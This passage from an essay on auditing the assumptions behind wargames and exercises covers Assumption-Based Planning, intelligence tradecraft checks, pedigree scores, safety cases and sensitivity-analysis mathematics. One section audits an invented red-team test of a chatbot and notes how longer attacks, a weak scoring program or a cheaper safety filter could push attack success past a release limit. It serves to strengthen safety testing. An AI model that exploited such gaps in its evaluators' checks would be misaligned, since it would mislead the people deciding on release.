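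The conflict is clearest when a sponsor wants the game to support an answer already chosen. Downes-Martin borrows three conditions from a study of scientific fraud: the culprits thought they already knew the answer, they were under career pressure, and they worked in a field where nobody expects experiments to be exactly repeatable. He thinks all three may apply to anyone with a stake in an important wargame. Because most wargames run only once, a sponsor who insists on an assumption that favors the chosen answer has much less reason to fear a repeat than a laboratory scientist who slants a result.

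His examples come from his own experience, and he names nobody. In one game, a senior officer above the director and the sponsor's representative forced a change during play, over the director's objections. The analysts lost information that the sponsor needed and could no longer relate events before the change to those after it. In another, a retired three-star officer leading a team redesigned the game as it went along, which damaged the results for the serving four-star officer who had commissioned it. Both interventions in effect started a new scenario halfway through an iteration. If the change had come between two iterations, with everything else the same, it might have been a useful test.

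People can influence a game without bad motives. A sponsor's staff once briefed Downes-Martin on their chief's highest priority. He refused to continue until he had met the sponsor in person, and the sponsor flatly contradicted them. As far as he reports, the staff had just assumed they knew what the game was for and had not been hiding anything.

Downes-Martin's main remedy is for the director to interview the sponsor for about an hour before any design begins. The director asks what the sponsor wants, why they want it, why they don't have it yet, and when they will leave their post. The third question can bring out failed attempts and political pressures, and the fourth shows how much time the game has to be useful. The director then writes up the answers in a one- to three-page paper for the sponsor to correct or sign.

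He intends the "why" question to narrow the game's purpose, but the answers also form a list of assumptions. In a game about a floating military base, the sponsor said that a sea base would be easier to protect than a land base because it was easier to disperse, that host countries might refuse or delay the use of their land, and that a sea base would get troops ashore faster. Each of these reasons could be false. If the sponsor is right about the host countries but wrong about the speed, the case for a sea base is weaker. A director with a written list can ask the sponsor which claims to test in the game and which to accept as given.

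Downes-Martin deals with senior players by recruiting them early, listening to their ideas while the design can still change, and replacing those who won't agree to play the game as designed. If a superior orders a change during play, the director should explain the likely damage, obey, and record in the final report who asked for the change and what effect it had. This record matters most when the change introduces an untested assumption, because it shows later readers where the assumption entered the game.

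He offers little evidence of how often these things happen. He is a game designer describing how other people spoil game designs, and he doesn't count the games in which senior people interfered or those in which their interference helped. It must sometimes help, since a general who stops a game because the supply rates are absurd may be the only person present who has moved a division. In *Your boss, players and sponsor*, the notes for a talk on the same subject, Downes-Martin (2012) remarks that people who hear a warning about what most people do think it applies to "everyone else, but not me". He aims this at the seniors, but it is also a fair warning to directors, who have their own assumptions to protect.

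### What hindsight adds to these cases

Nearly all of these cases became known because something went wrong or somebody complained, so they are a biased sample of exercises in general. Any exercise rests on hundreds of assumptions, and after a disaster an investigator can nearly always find a false one that nobody tested. If Japan had won at Midway, few people would remember Ugaki's ruling, and those who did might cite it as good umpiring.

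Suppose researchers find that an important assumption went untested in 8 of 10 exercises that led to bad decisions, and in 72 of 90 that led to good ones. The rate is 80% in both groups, so these figures don't show that leaving an important assumption untested makes a bad decision more likely.

| | Bad decision | Good decision | Share that went badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important assumption left untested | 8 | 72 | 8 of 80, or 10 per cent |
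| Important assumptions tested | 2 | 18 | 2 of 20, or 10 per cent |

In this invented example, testing made no difference. The eight failures looked like a pattern only because most exercises, successful or not, leave something important untested. Testing might help much more in real exercises, but we can't tell from the famous failures alone, because we would also need to look at exercises that went well.

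Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge what was foreseeable. In *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight*, Baruch Fischhoff (1975) gave people descriptions of obscure historical events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. He told some of them how the event had ended and asked everyone how likely the various endings had been. Those told an ending rated it as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to ignore what they knew. Members of a pandemic inquiry face the same difficulty because they can't forget which virus caused the pandemic.

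The hindsight objection applies to some of the five cases more than others. It barely applies to the RAND experiment, because the team compared runs with and without the missing factor and had no real defeat to guide them. GAO examined a working process before any war had tested it, although Congress asked for the review because the Pentagon was already having trouble with its methods. The objection is stronger against Downes-Martin, who chose his own examples, including Midway and Millennium Challenge, which are famous because of how they turned out. The British case falls in between. Officials rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak in Exercise Alice four years before Covid-19, so the Inquiry could call the alternative plausible without hindsight, though it may have needed hindsight to see how much the alternative mattered.

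A fair comparison would begin with a full list of exercises, such as every analytic wargame that one command ran over ten years, including the forgotten ones. The list would be drawn up without regard to what happened later. Researchers would take the assumptions from documents written before each game, and reviewers who did not know the outcome would judge which assumptions could plausibly have changed the decision. Other reviewers would judge the decision by what was knowable at the time, because luck also affects how a decision turns out. For example, the town's officials might wait for the firmer forecast with a doubtful bridge and get away with it nine times in ten.

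The exercises would also have to be comparable. Commands probably try harder to test assumptions when a decision is difficult and dangerous, and difficult decisions go wrong more often, so a simple count might make testing look harmful. The best protection would be to choose at random which planned exercises receive an independent search for assumptions and the money for an extra excursion or two.

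Most wargames concern wars that never happen, so there will be no outcome to check them against. Researchers could instead measure how often the extra excursions led the sponsor to a different choice. The Air Force's F-35 study shows that such work can identify a less risky option without waiting for a war. But a sponsor may not choose that option, and one example in an audit report can't establish how often sponsors do. The extra testing would be easy to justify for any costly decision if sponsors changed their minds in one exercise out of three, but if they did so in only one out of three hundred, a command with few analysts might reasonably keep them on other work.

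## Assumption audits

An organisation that can't afford another excursion can usually afford an assumption audit, because an audit needs only a few people and the exercise's documents. The auditors search for the exercise's assumptions, rank them and check which ones were tested. Planners, intelligence analysts, environmental modellers and safety engineers have developed methods for parts of this work, and an auditor can borrow from each.

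### Assumption-Based Planning

RAND developed Assumption-Based Planning while helping the US Army plan its doctrine up to 30 years ahead. The Army had been extrapolating trends, which lose their predictive power when the future is very uncertain. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) start from a finished plan and ask which assumptions about the world it depends on. Their method has five steps: list the important assumptions, find the vulnerable ones, and define signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions.

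Planners rarely write down the expectations about the world that led to their decisions. To list a plan's assumptions, Dewar and colleagues look for statements about what the organisation will do and infer what expectations would make those actions sensible. Statements that reflect a choice are the most useful. An army that stresses offensive operations must be expecting something about future battlefields, whereas a promise of high-quality soldiers reveals little, because no army would plan to have low-quality ones. Showing that a plan relies on an unstated assumption is harder. The team collects the passages that rely on it, works out how the plan would suffer if it were false, and checks whether anybody discussed what to do in that case. It also interviews the people who wrote the plan and reads speeches and earlier studies.

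A statement can still be an assumption even if its supporters insist it is a fact. Dewar and colleagues give the example of an exact count of the Iraqi army's tanks, which sounds like a fact but rests on indirect measurement. They expect the worst disruption to come from judgements that an organisation no longer recognises as judgements.

Dewar and colleagues call an assumption important if its failure would force significant changes to the organisation's plans. The Army had spent heavily on preparing to fight alongside allies, but it would have operated in the same way without them, so the assumption that allies would be present did not count as important. In the doctrine they studied, they found 15 explicit assumptions and 8 implicit ones. Of the nine they print as examples, they remark that only the implicit ones were arguably important. One of these was that American long-range weapons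 would be effective. An exercise plan could likewise list many assumptions and leave out the ones that matter most.

The second step is to find the vulnerable assumptions, which are those that a plausible event within the planning period would make false. To collect such events, the team used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see one another's answers and answer again. It asked 16 people at RAND, almost half of them serving Army officers, to imagine waking from a 30-year sleep. They had to guess the Army's new role after asking only ten yes-or-no questions about the world. Their questions, such as whether projectile weapons still dominated the battlefield, revealed which changes they thought possible. The team then matched these changes to the assumptions they would break and examined four of the pairs further. It had no systematic procedure for the matching and relied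 on people thinking hard.

Dewar calls the important assumptions "load-bearing" in his 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning*. An assumption that is both load-bearing and vulnerable is in effect decision-relevant, because it could plausibly fail and its failure would change the plan.

The remaining steps are to identify signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions for such an assumption. A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly shows the assumption becoming more or less secure, such as a certain reading on the river gauge near the town's bridge. A shaping action is usually meant to keep the assumption true, as when a crew clears debris from the bridge's piers. A hedging action prepares for its failure, as when officials arrange for boats. Dewar's own example is a dinner date that depends on an unreliable car. Repairing the car is a shaping action, and asking a neighbour to lend one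 is a hedging action.

Good signposts can be hard to find. At an Army workshop, participants looked for signs that the US Army was losing its leading role in keeping the peace around the world. Each United Nations peacekeeping mission would be some evidence, but they could not name a single event that would prove it. Signposts for new weapons were easier to find, because a rival usually demonstrates a new technology some time before putting it into service.

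To find hedging actions, Dewar and colleagues advise planners to imagine in some detail a world where the assumption has failed, decide how the organisation should respond, and identify what it would need to have done beforehand. An excursion can serve the same purpose in an exercise.

They also give a rule for when to act. Suppose the river gauge gives three hours' warning that the bridge will close, and boats take five hours to arrive. The officials must send for the boats now, because boats sent for after the warning would arrive two hours after the bridge closed. If the boats could arrive in two hours, the officials could wait for the warning. Without any warning, they could wait only if boats sent for after the bridge closed would still arrive soon enough.

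### The Key Assumptions Check

Intelligence analysts apply a similar method to judgements instead of plans. *A Tradecraft Primer*, a CIA handbook, divides the Key Assumptions Check into four steps. The analyst reviews the current line of thinking, writes down every premise behind it, challenges each premise, and keeps only those that must be true for the judgement to stand. The handbook recommends the check especially at the start of a project.

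The handbook's example is the search for the sniper who killed people around Washington in October 2002. Many investigators and reporters expected a lone white man in a white van, but there were two snipers, both black, in a blue car. As the handbook suggests, an explicit check of these assumptions might have kept the search wider, though false assumptions are easy to spot after an arrest.

*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016) examines how analysts use this and similar methods. It describes a CIA paper in which analysts identified four assumptions behind a widely shared judgement. For each assumption, they set out the evidence for and against it, the gaps in their information, and what would follow if it were wrong. They also asked whether it had once been true but no longer was. In an appendix, they rated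 their confidence in each assumption and how much the conclusion depended on it.

Asking whether an assumption has expired is especially useful for exercises because designers reuse so much old material. It would have caught the outdated night-flying figure in the RAND simulation if somebody had known the figure was there.

### Pedigree scores

Environmental modellers often link several computer models, so that the output of one becomes the input of the next, and they have to make assumptions wherever the models don't fit together. Kloprogge, van der Sluijs and Petersen (2005), in *A method for the analysis of assumptions in assessments*, set out to measure how much room each assumption leaves for the analyst's own preferences. A group of experts scores it from 0 to 2 on six criteria, and a low score means more room. The criteria are:

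- how far limits of time, money or data forced the choice
- how plausible the assumption is
- how many alternatives there were
- whether other analysts would have chosen the same
- whether the people affected would have chosen the same
- how far the choice depends on the analyst's views and interests

The experts also score the assumption's influence on the result, where 0 means it largely determines the final answer. An assumption with a low average and a low influence score is a weak link. The town's traffic figure of 750 people an hour is an example. The designers used the only table they had (0), the figure is acceptable (1), and they could have chosen many others (0). Several engineers and several residents would have picked the same figure (1 and 1), and nobody stood to gain from it (2). These scores average about 0.8. The influence score is 0 because the clearing time depends directly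 on the figure, so the figure is a weak link.

Kloprogge and colleagues tested the method on two measures in a Dutch government environmental forecast. The calculation of one measure, the number of deaths and emergency hospital admissions caused by ozone, contained 24 assumptions. The experts identified four weak links, including the assumptions that the global background level of ozone would stay constant and that today's worst weather would still be the worst in the future. Analysts can then replace a weak link, calculate the result under several alternatives, or at least add a sensitivity analysis and tell readers about it.

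Experts who discussed each criterion before scoring agreed more than those who scored alone, either because they had shared useful information or because they had talked one another into a consensus. Several experts found it hard to say what the people affected would have chosen.

A more serious drawback of averaging is that an assumption everybody shares scores well on agreement. British pandemic planners would probably have called influenza a plausible base case and expected most colleagues and ministers to choose it too, so its average score would have looked respectable even though the plans depended heavily on it. An auditor should therefore examine any assumption that strongly influences the result, whatever its average score.

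### Who framed the question

Saltelli, van der Sluijs and colleagues (2013) extended this kind of review to the reasons for using a model at all. Their method, sensitivity auditing, has seven rules. Ordinary sensitivity analysis, including the variance-based indices that divide the uncertainty in a result among its inputs, covers only part of what they require. The auditor also looks for unstated assumptions, checks whether analysts have understated the uncertainty in their inputs to get a definite answer, and asks whether the model is being used to impress people rather than inform them. The rule to "do the right sums" means checking that the analysts answered the right question before checking their arithmetic.

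The mayor's question about waiting 12 hours would fail this check because it left out the option of moving the patients later than everybody else. No sensitivity analysis of the traffic rate could have revealed this omission. A sensitivity auditor would ask who chose the question, who gains from the answer, and what the nursing home's staff would have asked.

The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) includes a quick version of this check for analysts. It warns against questions that contain their own answer, such as where Iraq's weapons of mass destruction are, and questions driven by an assumption, such as whether Taiwan's government will collapse when China launches rockets at it. The agency advises analysts to paraphrase the question, reverse it, and broaden or narrow it. They can also ask why someone wants to know, then ask why about the answer. The agency says this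 takes five to ten minutes with practice.

An audit that asks who framed the question can annoy whoever framed it. Dewar and colleagues suggest compiling the list of assumptions without regard to politics, then letting the organisation's leaders decide whether to shorten it. Anyone can then see the political choices by comparing the two lists, provided somebody has kept the full one.

### Safety cases

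A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers prepare safety cases for railways, nuclear plants and military aircraft. They often draw the argument as a diagram, with the main claim at the top, the evidence at the bottom and a special symbol for assumptions. An auditor can then trace what each assumption supports. For example, an AI company's claim that its model can't help anyone build a weapon may depend on the assumption that the testers brought out everything the model could do.

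Writing the argument down doesn't guarantee that anyone examines it. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official review, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious fire hazards. The safety case failed because the people preparing it assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, since it had flown for 30 years, and treated the whole exercise as paperwork.

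The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a similar requirement for companies that choose to sign it. They must report on each model that could pose a systemic risk, explaining why the risks are acceptable and naming the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. They must also update the report if they have reason to believe the justification has been materially undermined.

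Each of these conditions describes an assumption failing. For example, a company that assumes every customer will use the model with its safety filter would write that the justification fails if someone removes the filter. That condition also serves as a signpost. However, a company could name several conditions without testing them or finding out how close any of them is to being met.

### An audit of a red-team exercise

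Suppose a company will release a chatbot only if fewer than 5 per cent of attacks on it succeed. Its testers make 1,000 attempts to get instructions for breaking into a computer network, and a scoring program marks 20 as successful. The attack success rate is 2 per cent, so the testers recommend release. Two auditors who had no part in the test then read the threat model, the test plan and the release schedule, and list eight assumptions.

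| Assumption | Did the testers vary it? | Attack success rate after a plausible change | Could it alter the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers write in English | Yes, in three other languages | 3 per cent | No |
| Attackers use the phone app | Yes, on the website | 2 per cent | No |
| Attackers have free accounts | Yes, with paid accounts | 2 per cent | No |
| Attackers start a new conversation each time | Yes, by continuing old ones | 3 per cent | No |
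| Attackers give up after ten messages | Yes, with 100 messages | 9 per cent | Yes |
| Attackers know no more about security than the testers | No | Unknown, but could exceed 5 per cent | Yes |
| The scoring program recognises most successful attacks | No | 6 per cent if it recognises one in three | Yes |
| The public version has the same safety filter | No | Unknown, but could exceed 5 per cent | Yes |

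Coverage is the number of assumptions that the testers varied, divided by the number on the list. Here it is 5/8, or about 63 per cent. Only four of the listed assumptions are decision-relevant, and the testers varied one of them, so coverage of the decision-relevant assumptions is 1/4, or 25 per cent. The testers had varied the assumptions they could change with a menu or a translator.

The one decision-relevant test was worth doing, because when the success rate rose to 9 per cent, the company began locking accounts after ten messages asking for forbidden help. The lockout was a shaping action because it made the ten-message assumption true.

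The auditors found the last assumption by comparing the test plan, which named one safety filter, with the release schedule, which included a switch to a cheaper one. They found the assumption about the scoring program by noticing that nobody had discussed what would happen if the program missed a success.

Repeating the exercise isn't necessary to see that the scoring program could change the decision. The program marked 20 of the 1,000 attacks as successful, and the company's limit is 50. If the program recognises 40 per cent of successes or fewer, at least 50 attacks really succeeded and the model fails. A person could check for missed successes by rereading a random 100 of the 980 attacks marked as failures. If 30 of the 980 had really succeeded, the sample would miss all of them only about 4 per cent of the time, so finding none would be good evidence that the true rate is below the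 limit.

Testing the other two would cost more, because the company would have to rerun the attacks with the cheaper filter and hire experienced attackers. If it couldn't afford both before the release, it could keep the old filter, which would be another shaping action, and hire the attackers.

Coverage is easy to manipulate. If the testers counted each of the three extra languages as a separate assumption, overall coverage would rise to 7/10 without any further testing. Reports should therefore list the assumptions beside the coverage figure. The denominator also includes only the assumptions that the auditors thought of. If there were a fifth decision-relevant assumption that nobody noticed or tested, the true coverage of those assumptions would be 1/5 rather than 1/4.

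### Evidence that the techniques work

Dewar reports that a typical application of Assumption-Based Planning finds one or two implicit assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable, often to the planners' amazement. In late 2000, his team told a manufacturer that its plans seemed to assume an endless economic boom. The head of planning was taken aback but agreed to consider a downturn, and the market fell before the company had finished. This anecdote comes from the method's inventor, who is likely to remember its successes. Dewar and colleagues had conceded in 1993 that nothing done in the short term could prove that a planning method worked. They proposed to judge it by whether planners found it useful, which is a weak test because a method that doesn't work may still reassure planners.

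Artner and colleagues tried to assess the results of using structured techniques, a family that includes the Key Assumptions Check, alternative scenarios and lists of warning signs. They read 63 papers from American intelligence agencies and found that 18 showed some use of these techniques. They judged that these 18 generally considered a wider range of outcomes and implications than the others, which tended to predict that current trends would continue. Some papers from the National Intelligence Council listed their key assumptions at the front but never explored what would follow if one were false. One memo relied on a crucial assumption that the reviewers thought was open to challenge.

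The review was a pilot, and Artner and colleagues do not claim that its findings apply to all intelligence work. The analysts chose when to use a structured technique, and may have done so when a subject had obvious alternatives. The reviewers judged quality by reading the papers and didn't check whether the predictions came true. Their result supports the claim that structured techniques broaden a paper, but doesn't show that they make it more accurate.

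Experiments on accuracy have had mixed results. Many tested the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts list every explanation they can think of and look for evidence against each one. Artner and colleagues summarise two early studies. In the first, published in 2000, structured testing of hypotheses markedly improved military analysts' accuracy in one experiment but made little difference in another. In the second, from 2004, the technique made people less likely to favour evidence for what they already believed, but only if they had no professional background in intelligence.

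Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) later tested the technique on British intelligence analysts. Those who had learned it were slightly less accurate at judging probabilities than colleagues from the same intake who used no particular method. The researchers then cut the average error by 61 per cent statistically, by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent and averaging them across analysts.

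None of these experiments tested an assumption audit. An auditor only has to say that an assumption could be false and that nobody checked it, which is easier than estimating how likely it is to be false. The disappointing results may therefore not apply to audits, but they are a reason not to rely on a method merely because it is orderly.

Researchers could test an audit method directly and fairly easily. They could take the plans for several exercises, insert a few decision-relevant assumptions they knew to be false, and give the plans to two randomly assigned groups of readers. One group would use the audit method, and the other would spend the same amount of time reading carefully. Comparing how many of the inserted assumptions each group found would show whether the method improved on careful reading, at least for the kinds of mistakes researchers can invent.

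### Auditors with the same blind spots

The main objection to audits is that auditors often come from the same profession as the designers and may take the same things for granted. Kloprogge and colleagues accept that every analyst has blind spots. Everybody who filled in the evaluation form at the end of their workshop felt that the group had found the main assumptions, but they couldn't have reported any that they hadn't noticed. The ozone group also lacked expertise on some parts of the calculation because three people did not attend.

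If two audit teams work independently, comparing their lists gives an estimate of how many assumptions both missed. Suppose one team finds 12 assumptions and the other finds 10, with 8 on both lists. The second team has found two-thirds of the first team's assumptions. If its 10 are also two-thirds of all the assumptions that exist, the total is 15. The two lists together contain 14, so about one is still missing. Software engineers estimate the number of undiscovered faults in this way. But if both teams trained at the same staff college, they will tend to notice and overlook the same things, so their lists will overlap more and the estimate of what is missing will be too low.

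One response is to bring in outsiders. Dewar and colleagues want people who know the organisation to list its assumptions, but think it almost better for outsiders to identify the changes that could break them. Dewar also suggests showing a newcomer the list under the heading "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of." The newcomer will often add something that seems too obvious to have been left out, and he says this reveals some of the most critical assumptions.

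Outsiders may lack the knowledge to judge what they find. *Why Tradecraft Will Not Save Intelligence Analysis*, an essay in War on the Rocks, argues that generic methods such as the Key Assumptions Check can't replace expertise, because an analyst still has to understand how a foreign political system works and what a report from inside it means. Likewise, in an exercise, an outsider might ask whether the town's bridge could close, but an engineer would have to say how high the water must be to close it. An audit team therefore needs both outsiders and experts.

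Another response is to appoint a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the exercise's assumptions, but this works less well than one might expect. Artner and colleagues cite academic studies in which devil's advocates did not necessarily make people re-examine their assumptions and sometimes left them more confident. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that people produced more and better ideas in response to real disagreement than to role-played disagreement. An organisation that wants an adversarial review should therefore choose someone who already doubts the plan, such as an officer from a rival service or a researcher who has criticised the company's tests.

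New players can find assumptions that no reader of the documents would, because they try things the designers never considered, as players in replayed wargames have done. An auditor with the exercise's documents would probably have missed the RAND simulation's night-flying figure, which was buried in a program, but the players could see that their losses looked wrong. If the staff had told them to accept the exercise's assumptions and carry on, the figure would have stayed in the program for the next game.

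## The mathematics of sensitivity analysis

An audit gives designers a list of assumptions worth varying, but they still have to choose which scenarios to run. Changing one assumption at a time is the obvious plan. It requires few runs and is easy to explain, but it can miss the assumptions that matter most.

Suppose a garrison on a small island expects an attack. The defence holds if the minefield off the beach is intact (assumption A) or if reinforcements arrive on time (assumption B), and either alone is enough. In the base case, both assumptions are true.

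### One assumption at a time

Let k be the number of assumptions, x₁ to xₖ their values, and y the result. The model, whether a computer program or a set of wargame rules, is a function f that turns the values into the result:

y = f(x₁, x₂, …, xₖ)

An assumption that can only be true or false has the value 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. For the garrison, k is 2, and y is 1 if the defence holds and 0 if it falls:

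y = A + B − AB

The last term keeps y at 1 when both assumptions are true.

A one-at-a-time test starts from the base case and changes a single assumption while the others stay fixed. The effect of the i-th assumption, xᵢ, is the change in the outcome y divided by the change in xᵢ. Suppose the base case assumes that the mines protecting an island are in place and that reinforcements will arrive on time, and either is enough to save the garrison. The defence then holds in the base case, in the run where the enemy has swept the mines, and in the run where the reinforcements are late. Both effects are 0, so the analyst reports that neither assumption matters, even though the island falls if both are false.

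The method gives the right answer when the effects of different assumptions can be added together, but in the town's exercise they can't. Closing the bridge adds 12 hours to the 8-hour evacuation and the extra cars add 3, so an analyst who tested each separately would expect 23 hours if both happened, just inside the 24 available. But extra cars slow the hill road in the same proportion as they slow the bridge, which raises the time with the bridge closed from 20 hours to 27.5. The 4.5-hour difference between the two estimates is an interaction, because the effect of the cars depends on whether the bridge is open.

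*Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) uses a geometrical argument to show how few scenarios an analysis can reach by varying one assumption at a time. If each assumption can take any value in a range, the possible scenarios fill a cube with one dimension per assumption. Moving one assumption at a time from the centre to the edge of its range never leaves the largest sphere that fits inside the cube. With three assumptions, that sphere fills about half the cube, but with ten it fills only about a quarter of one per cent.

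The unexplored part of the cube can be large without being important. If the effects of the assumptions add up, we can predict the results there from one-at-a-time runs. But those runs can't show whether the effects add up, because they never change two assumptions together.

### Every combination, or a chosen fraction

A full factorial design runs every combination of values, which takes 2ᵏ runs for k two-valued assumptions. The garrison example has two assumptions, so it takes four runs. The main effect of an assumption is the average result when it is true minus the average when it is false. The defence always holds when A is true and half the time when A is false, so A's main effect is 0.5. B's main effect is also 0.5.

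The four runs also measure the interaction, which is half the difference between A's effect when B is true and its effect when B is false. Those effects are 0 and 1, so the interaction is −0.5. The minus sign means each assumption matters less when the other is true.

Each added assumption doubles the number of runs. A fractional factorial design runs only some of the combinations, which saves time but mixes some effects together. Suppose the analyst adds a third assumption, C, that the attack comes by day. In fact, C makes no difference. Testing every combination would take eight runs, but the analyst does only four, making C true when A and B are both true or both false, and false otherwise.

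| Minefield intact (A) | Reinforcements on time (B) | Attack by day (C) | Defence holds (y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Yes | No | No | 1 |
| No | Yes | No | 1 |
| No | No | Yes | 0 |

The estimates for A and B are still correct. But the defence holds in one of the two daylight runs and in both night runs, so C appears to have an effect of −0.5. The analyst would conclude that daylight is as harmful as losing the minefield. That false effect is the interaction between A and B, which this set of runs can't distinguish from the effect of C. Statisticians call this aliasing. A larger fraction reduces it, and the full eight runs remove it.

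In 1946, Robin Plackett and J. P. Burman published a family of fractional designs that need very few runs. A design with N runs, where N is a multiple of four, can test up to N − 1 two-valued assumptions. For 25 assumptions, the smallest such design has 28 runs. Each assumption is true in 14 runs and false in the other 14, and each of the four true/false combinations of any two assumptions occurs in 7 runs.

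Suppose A and B are among 25 assumptions, and the other 23 are irrelevant. One-at-a-time testing takes 26 runs and finds neither. The Plackett-Burman design finds both with two more runs. The defence holds in all 14 runs with A true but in only 7 of the 14 with A false, so the main effect is again 0.5.

The design also gives more precise estimates when luck affects the results. Suppose dice add random variation to each run, with a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of σ². A one-at-a-time effect is the difference between two single runs, so its variance is 2σ². A Plackett-Burman effect is the difference between two averages of 14 runs, so its variance is σ²/14 + σ²/14, or σ²/7. One-at-a-time testing would have to do every run 14 times, for 364 runs in all, to be as precise.

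The design's drawback is aliasing, which means that the interaction between A and B distorts the estimates for all 23 irrelevant assumptions, giving each a false effect of at least 0.07 in one direction or the other. With several strong interactions, the false effects could hide the real ones. Running the design again with every value reversed stops interactions between pairs from distorting the main effects, but it brings the total to 56 runs and still doesn't show which pairs interact. The design is therefore best for screening, which means picking out a few assumptions for closer study.

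### Morris screening

The statistician Max Morris proposed another screening method in 1991. It changes one assumption at a time, but from many starting points instead of one. The analyst picks a random scenario and changes each assumption once, in random order, leaving earlier changes in place. With k assumptions, each such path takes k + 1 runs, so r paths take r(k + 1) runs. Ten paths through 25 assumptions take 260 runs.

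Each step gives an elementary effect, the change in y divided by the change in xᵢ. The average absolute value of an assumption's elementary effects measures its importance. Their standard deviation shows whether the effect depends on where the step was taken.

For the garrison, the elementary effect of A is 0 whenever B is true and 1 whenever B is false. Over many paths, the average approaches 0.5 and the standard deviation also approaches 0.5. If A's effect simply added to the others, the standard deviation would be 0. The analyst learns that A matters and that its effect depends on something else, but not that the something else is B. (When an assumption can take many values, a large standard deviation may only mean that its own effect is uneven across the range.)

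A small number of paths can also miss an effect that appears only in rare circumstances. If an assumption matters only when five others are all false, a random scenario has a 1-in-32 chance of meeting that condition, so ten paths will miss the effect about 73 per cent of the time.

### Sobol indices

The Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol developed indices that divide the variance of the result among the assumptions. Calculating them requires a probability for each value of each assumption. Suppose A and B are independent and each is true half the time. The defence then holds in three cases out of four, so the variance of y is V(y) = 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16.

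The first-order index of an assumption is

Sᵢ = V(E(y | xᵢ)) / V(y)

E(y | xᵢ) is the average result when xᵢ is known and the other assumptions vary. If A is true, the average is 1, and if A is false, it is 1/2. These values lie 1/4 above and below the overall average of 3/4, so their variance is (1/4)², or 1/16. Dividing by the total variance, 3/16, gives a first-order index of 1/3. Saltelli and colleagues describe the index as the fraction of the variance that would disappear, on average, if that assumption were fixed. B also has an index of 1/3, and the remaining third of the variance comes from the interaction between A and B.

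The total index includes the interactions:

Tᵢ = E(V(y | x₋ᵢ)) / V(y)

Here x₋ᵢ means every assumption except xᵢ, so V(y | x₋ᵢ) is the variance that remains when all the others are known. If B is true, the defence holds whatever happens to the minefield, and no variance remains. If B is false, the outcome depends on A, and the variance is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The average of 0 and 1/4 is 1/8, and dividing it by 3/16 gives a total index of 2/3 for A. The total index for B is also 2/3. The two indices add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction.

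An assumption with a high first-order index is worth researching by itself. If an assumption's total index is zero, an analyst can fix it anywhere in its range without affecting the result. A low first-order index doesn't justify fixing an assumption, because it may still affect the result through its interactions with other assumptions.

Both indices also depend on how likely each assumption is to be true. If A and B are each true nine times in ten, the first-order index of each falls to 1/11 and the total index rises to 10/11. The garrison is now in danger only in the rare case that both assumptions are false, so most of the variance comes from their interaction. Reporting only the first-order indices would make both assumptions look minor.

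These readings also require the assumptions to be independent. If the same storm could scatter the mines and delay the ships, A and B would tend to fail together, and the variance would no longer divide neatly between them.

Analysts usually estimate the indices by random sampling. They draw two lists of N scenarios and then, for each assumption, make a copy of the first list in which only that assumption takes its values from the second. For k assumptions, this requires N(k + 2) runs, or 27,000 with 25 assumptions and lists of 1,000 scenarios.

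| Method | Runs for 25 two-valued assumptions | Finding for A, with A and B each true half the time | What the analyst gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 26 | No effect | All interactions, and every scenario more than one change from the base case |
| Plackett-Burman | 28 | Main effect of 0.5 | A clear separation of main effects from interactions |
| Morris, ten paths | 260 | Average effect near 0.5, with a large spread | The identity of the interacting assumptions, and probably rare effects |
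| Sobol indices, lists of 1,000 | 27,000 | First-order index near 1/3, total near 2/3 | Exact values, and the identity of the interacting assumptions |
| Every combination | 33,554,432 | All of the above, exactly, and the interaction with B | Time |

The last figure, 2²⁵, is the 33.5 million that the CSIS designers cite for their Taiwan wargame. A program that took one second per run would finish in a little over a year. Human players completing one game a day would need about 92,000 years, so wargame designers can realistically consider only the first two rows, and even 28 games would be a large project.

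### How analysts test their models in practice

One-at-a-time testing remains common even among researchers whose computers could do much more. Saltelli and colleagues found about 6,000 journal articles from 2012 to 2017 on sensitivity analysis, uncertainty and models, and took the 20 most cited in each of 19 subject areas. Many articles appeared under several subjects, so they read 324 in all, of which 280 contained relevant analysis.

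They classified 41 per cent of the sensitivity analyses as global, meaning that the researchers tested combinations of values across the whole range. Another 34 per cent changed one input at a time, and the remaining 25 per cent were unclear or missing. Changing one input at a time is adequate for a linear model, in which effects add up, but only about 7 per cent of the models were clearly linear and 61 per cent were clearly not. Twenty-four papers contained only an uncertainty analysis, which measures how uncertain the result is but not which assumptions are responsible.

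The paper's overall figures are harder to use because it doesn't reconcile them. The abstract says that 42 per cent of papers fail to explore the possible combinations properly, while the conclusion says that up to 65 per cent use inadequate methods, or a little over 20 per cent on the most generous reading. The count of 34 per cent is the safest to quote. The reviewers had also helped to develop the global methods they recommended. They did not rerun the models, and an inadequate test can still reach the right conclusion by luck, so "false" in the title is too strong.

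Saltelli and colleagues give plausible explanations for the habit of changing one input at a time. The results are easy to interpret, and researchers copy methods from well-known papers. Changing many inputs together is also more likely to crash a program, though Saltelli and colleagues count this as an advantage because it exposes errors. An honest analysis may also show that a project could bring either large gains or large losses, which its sponsor may not want to hear.

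### From outcomes to decisions

The effects and indices above describe only the result. To see how an assumption affects the decision, an analyst can calculate its break-even value, at which two choices are equally good. For the town's officials, the break-even value was a traffic rate of 500 people an hour.

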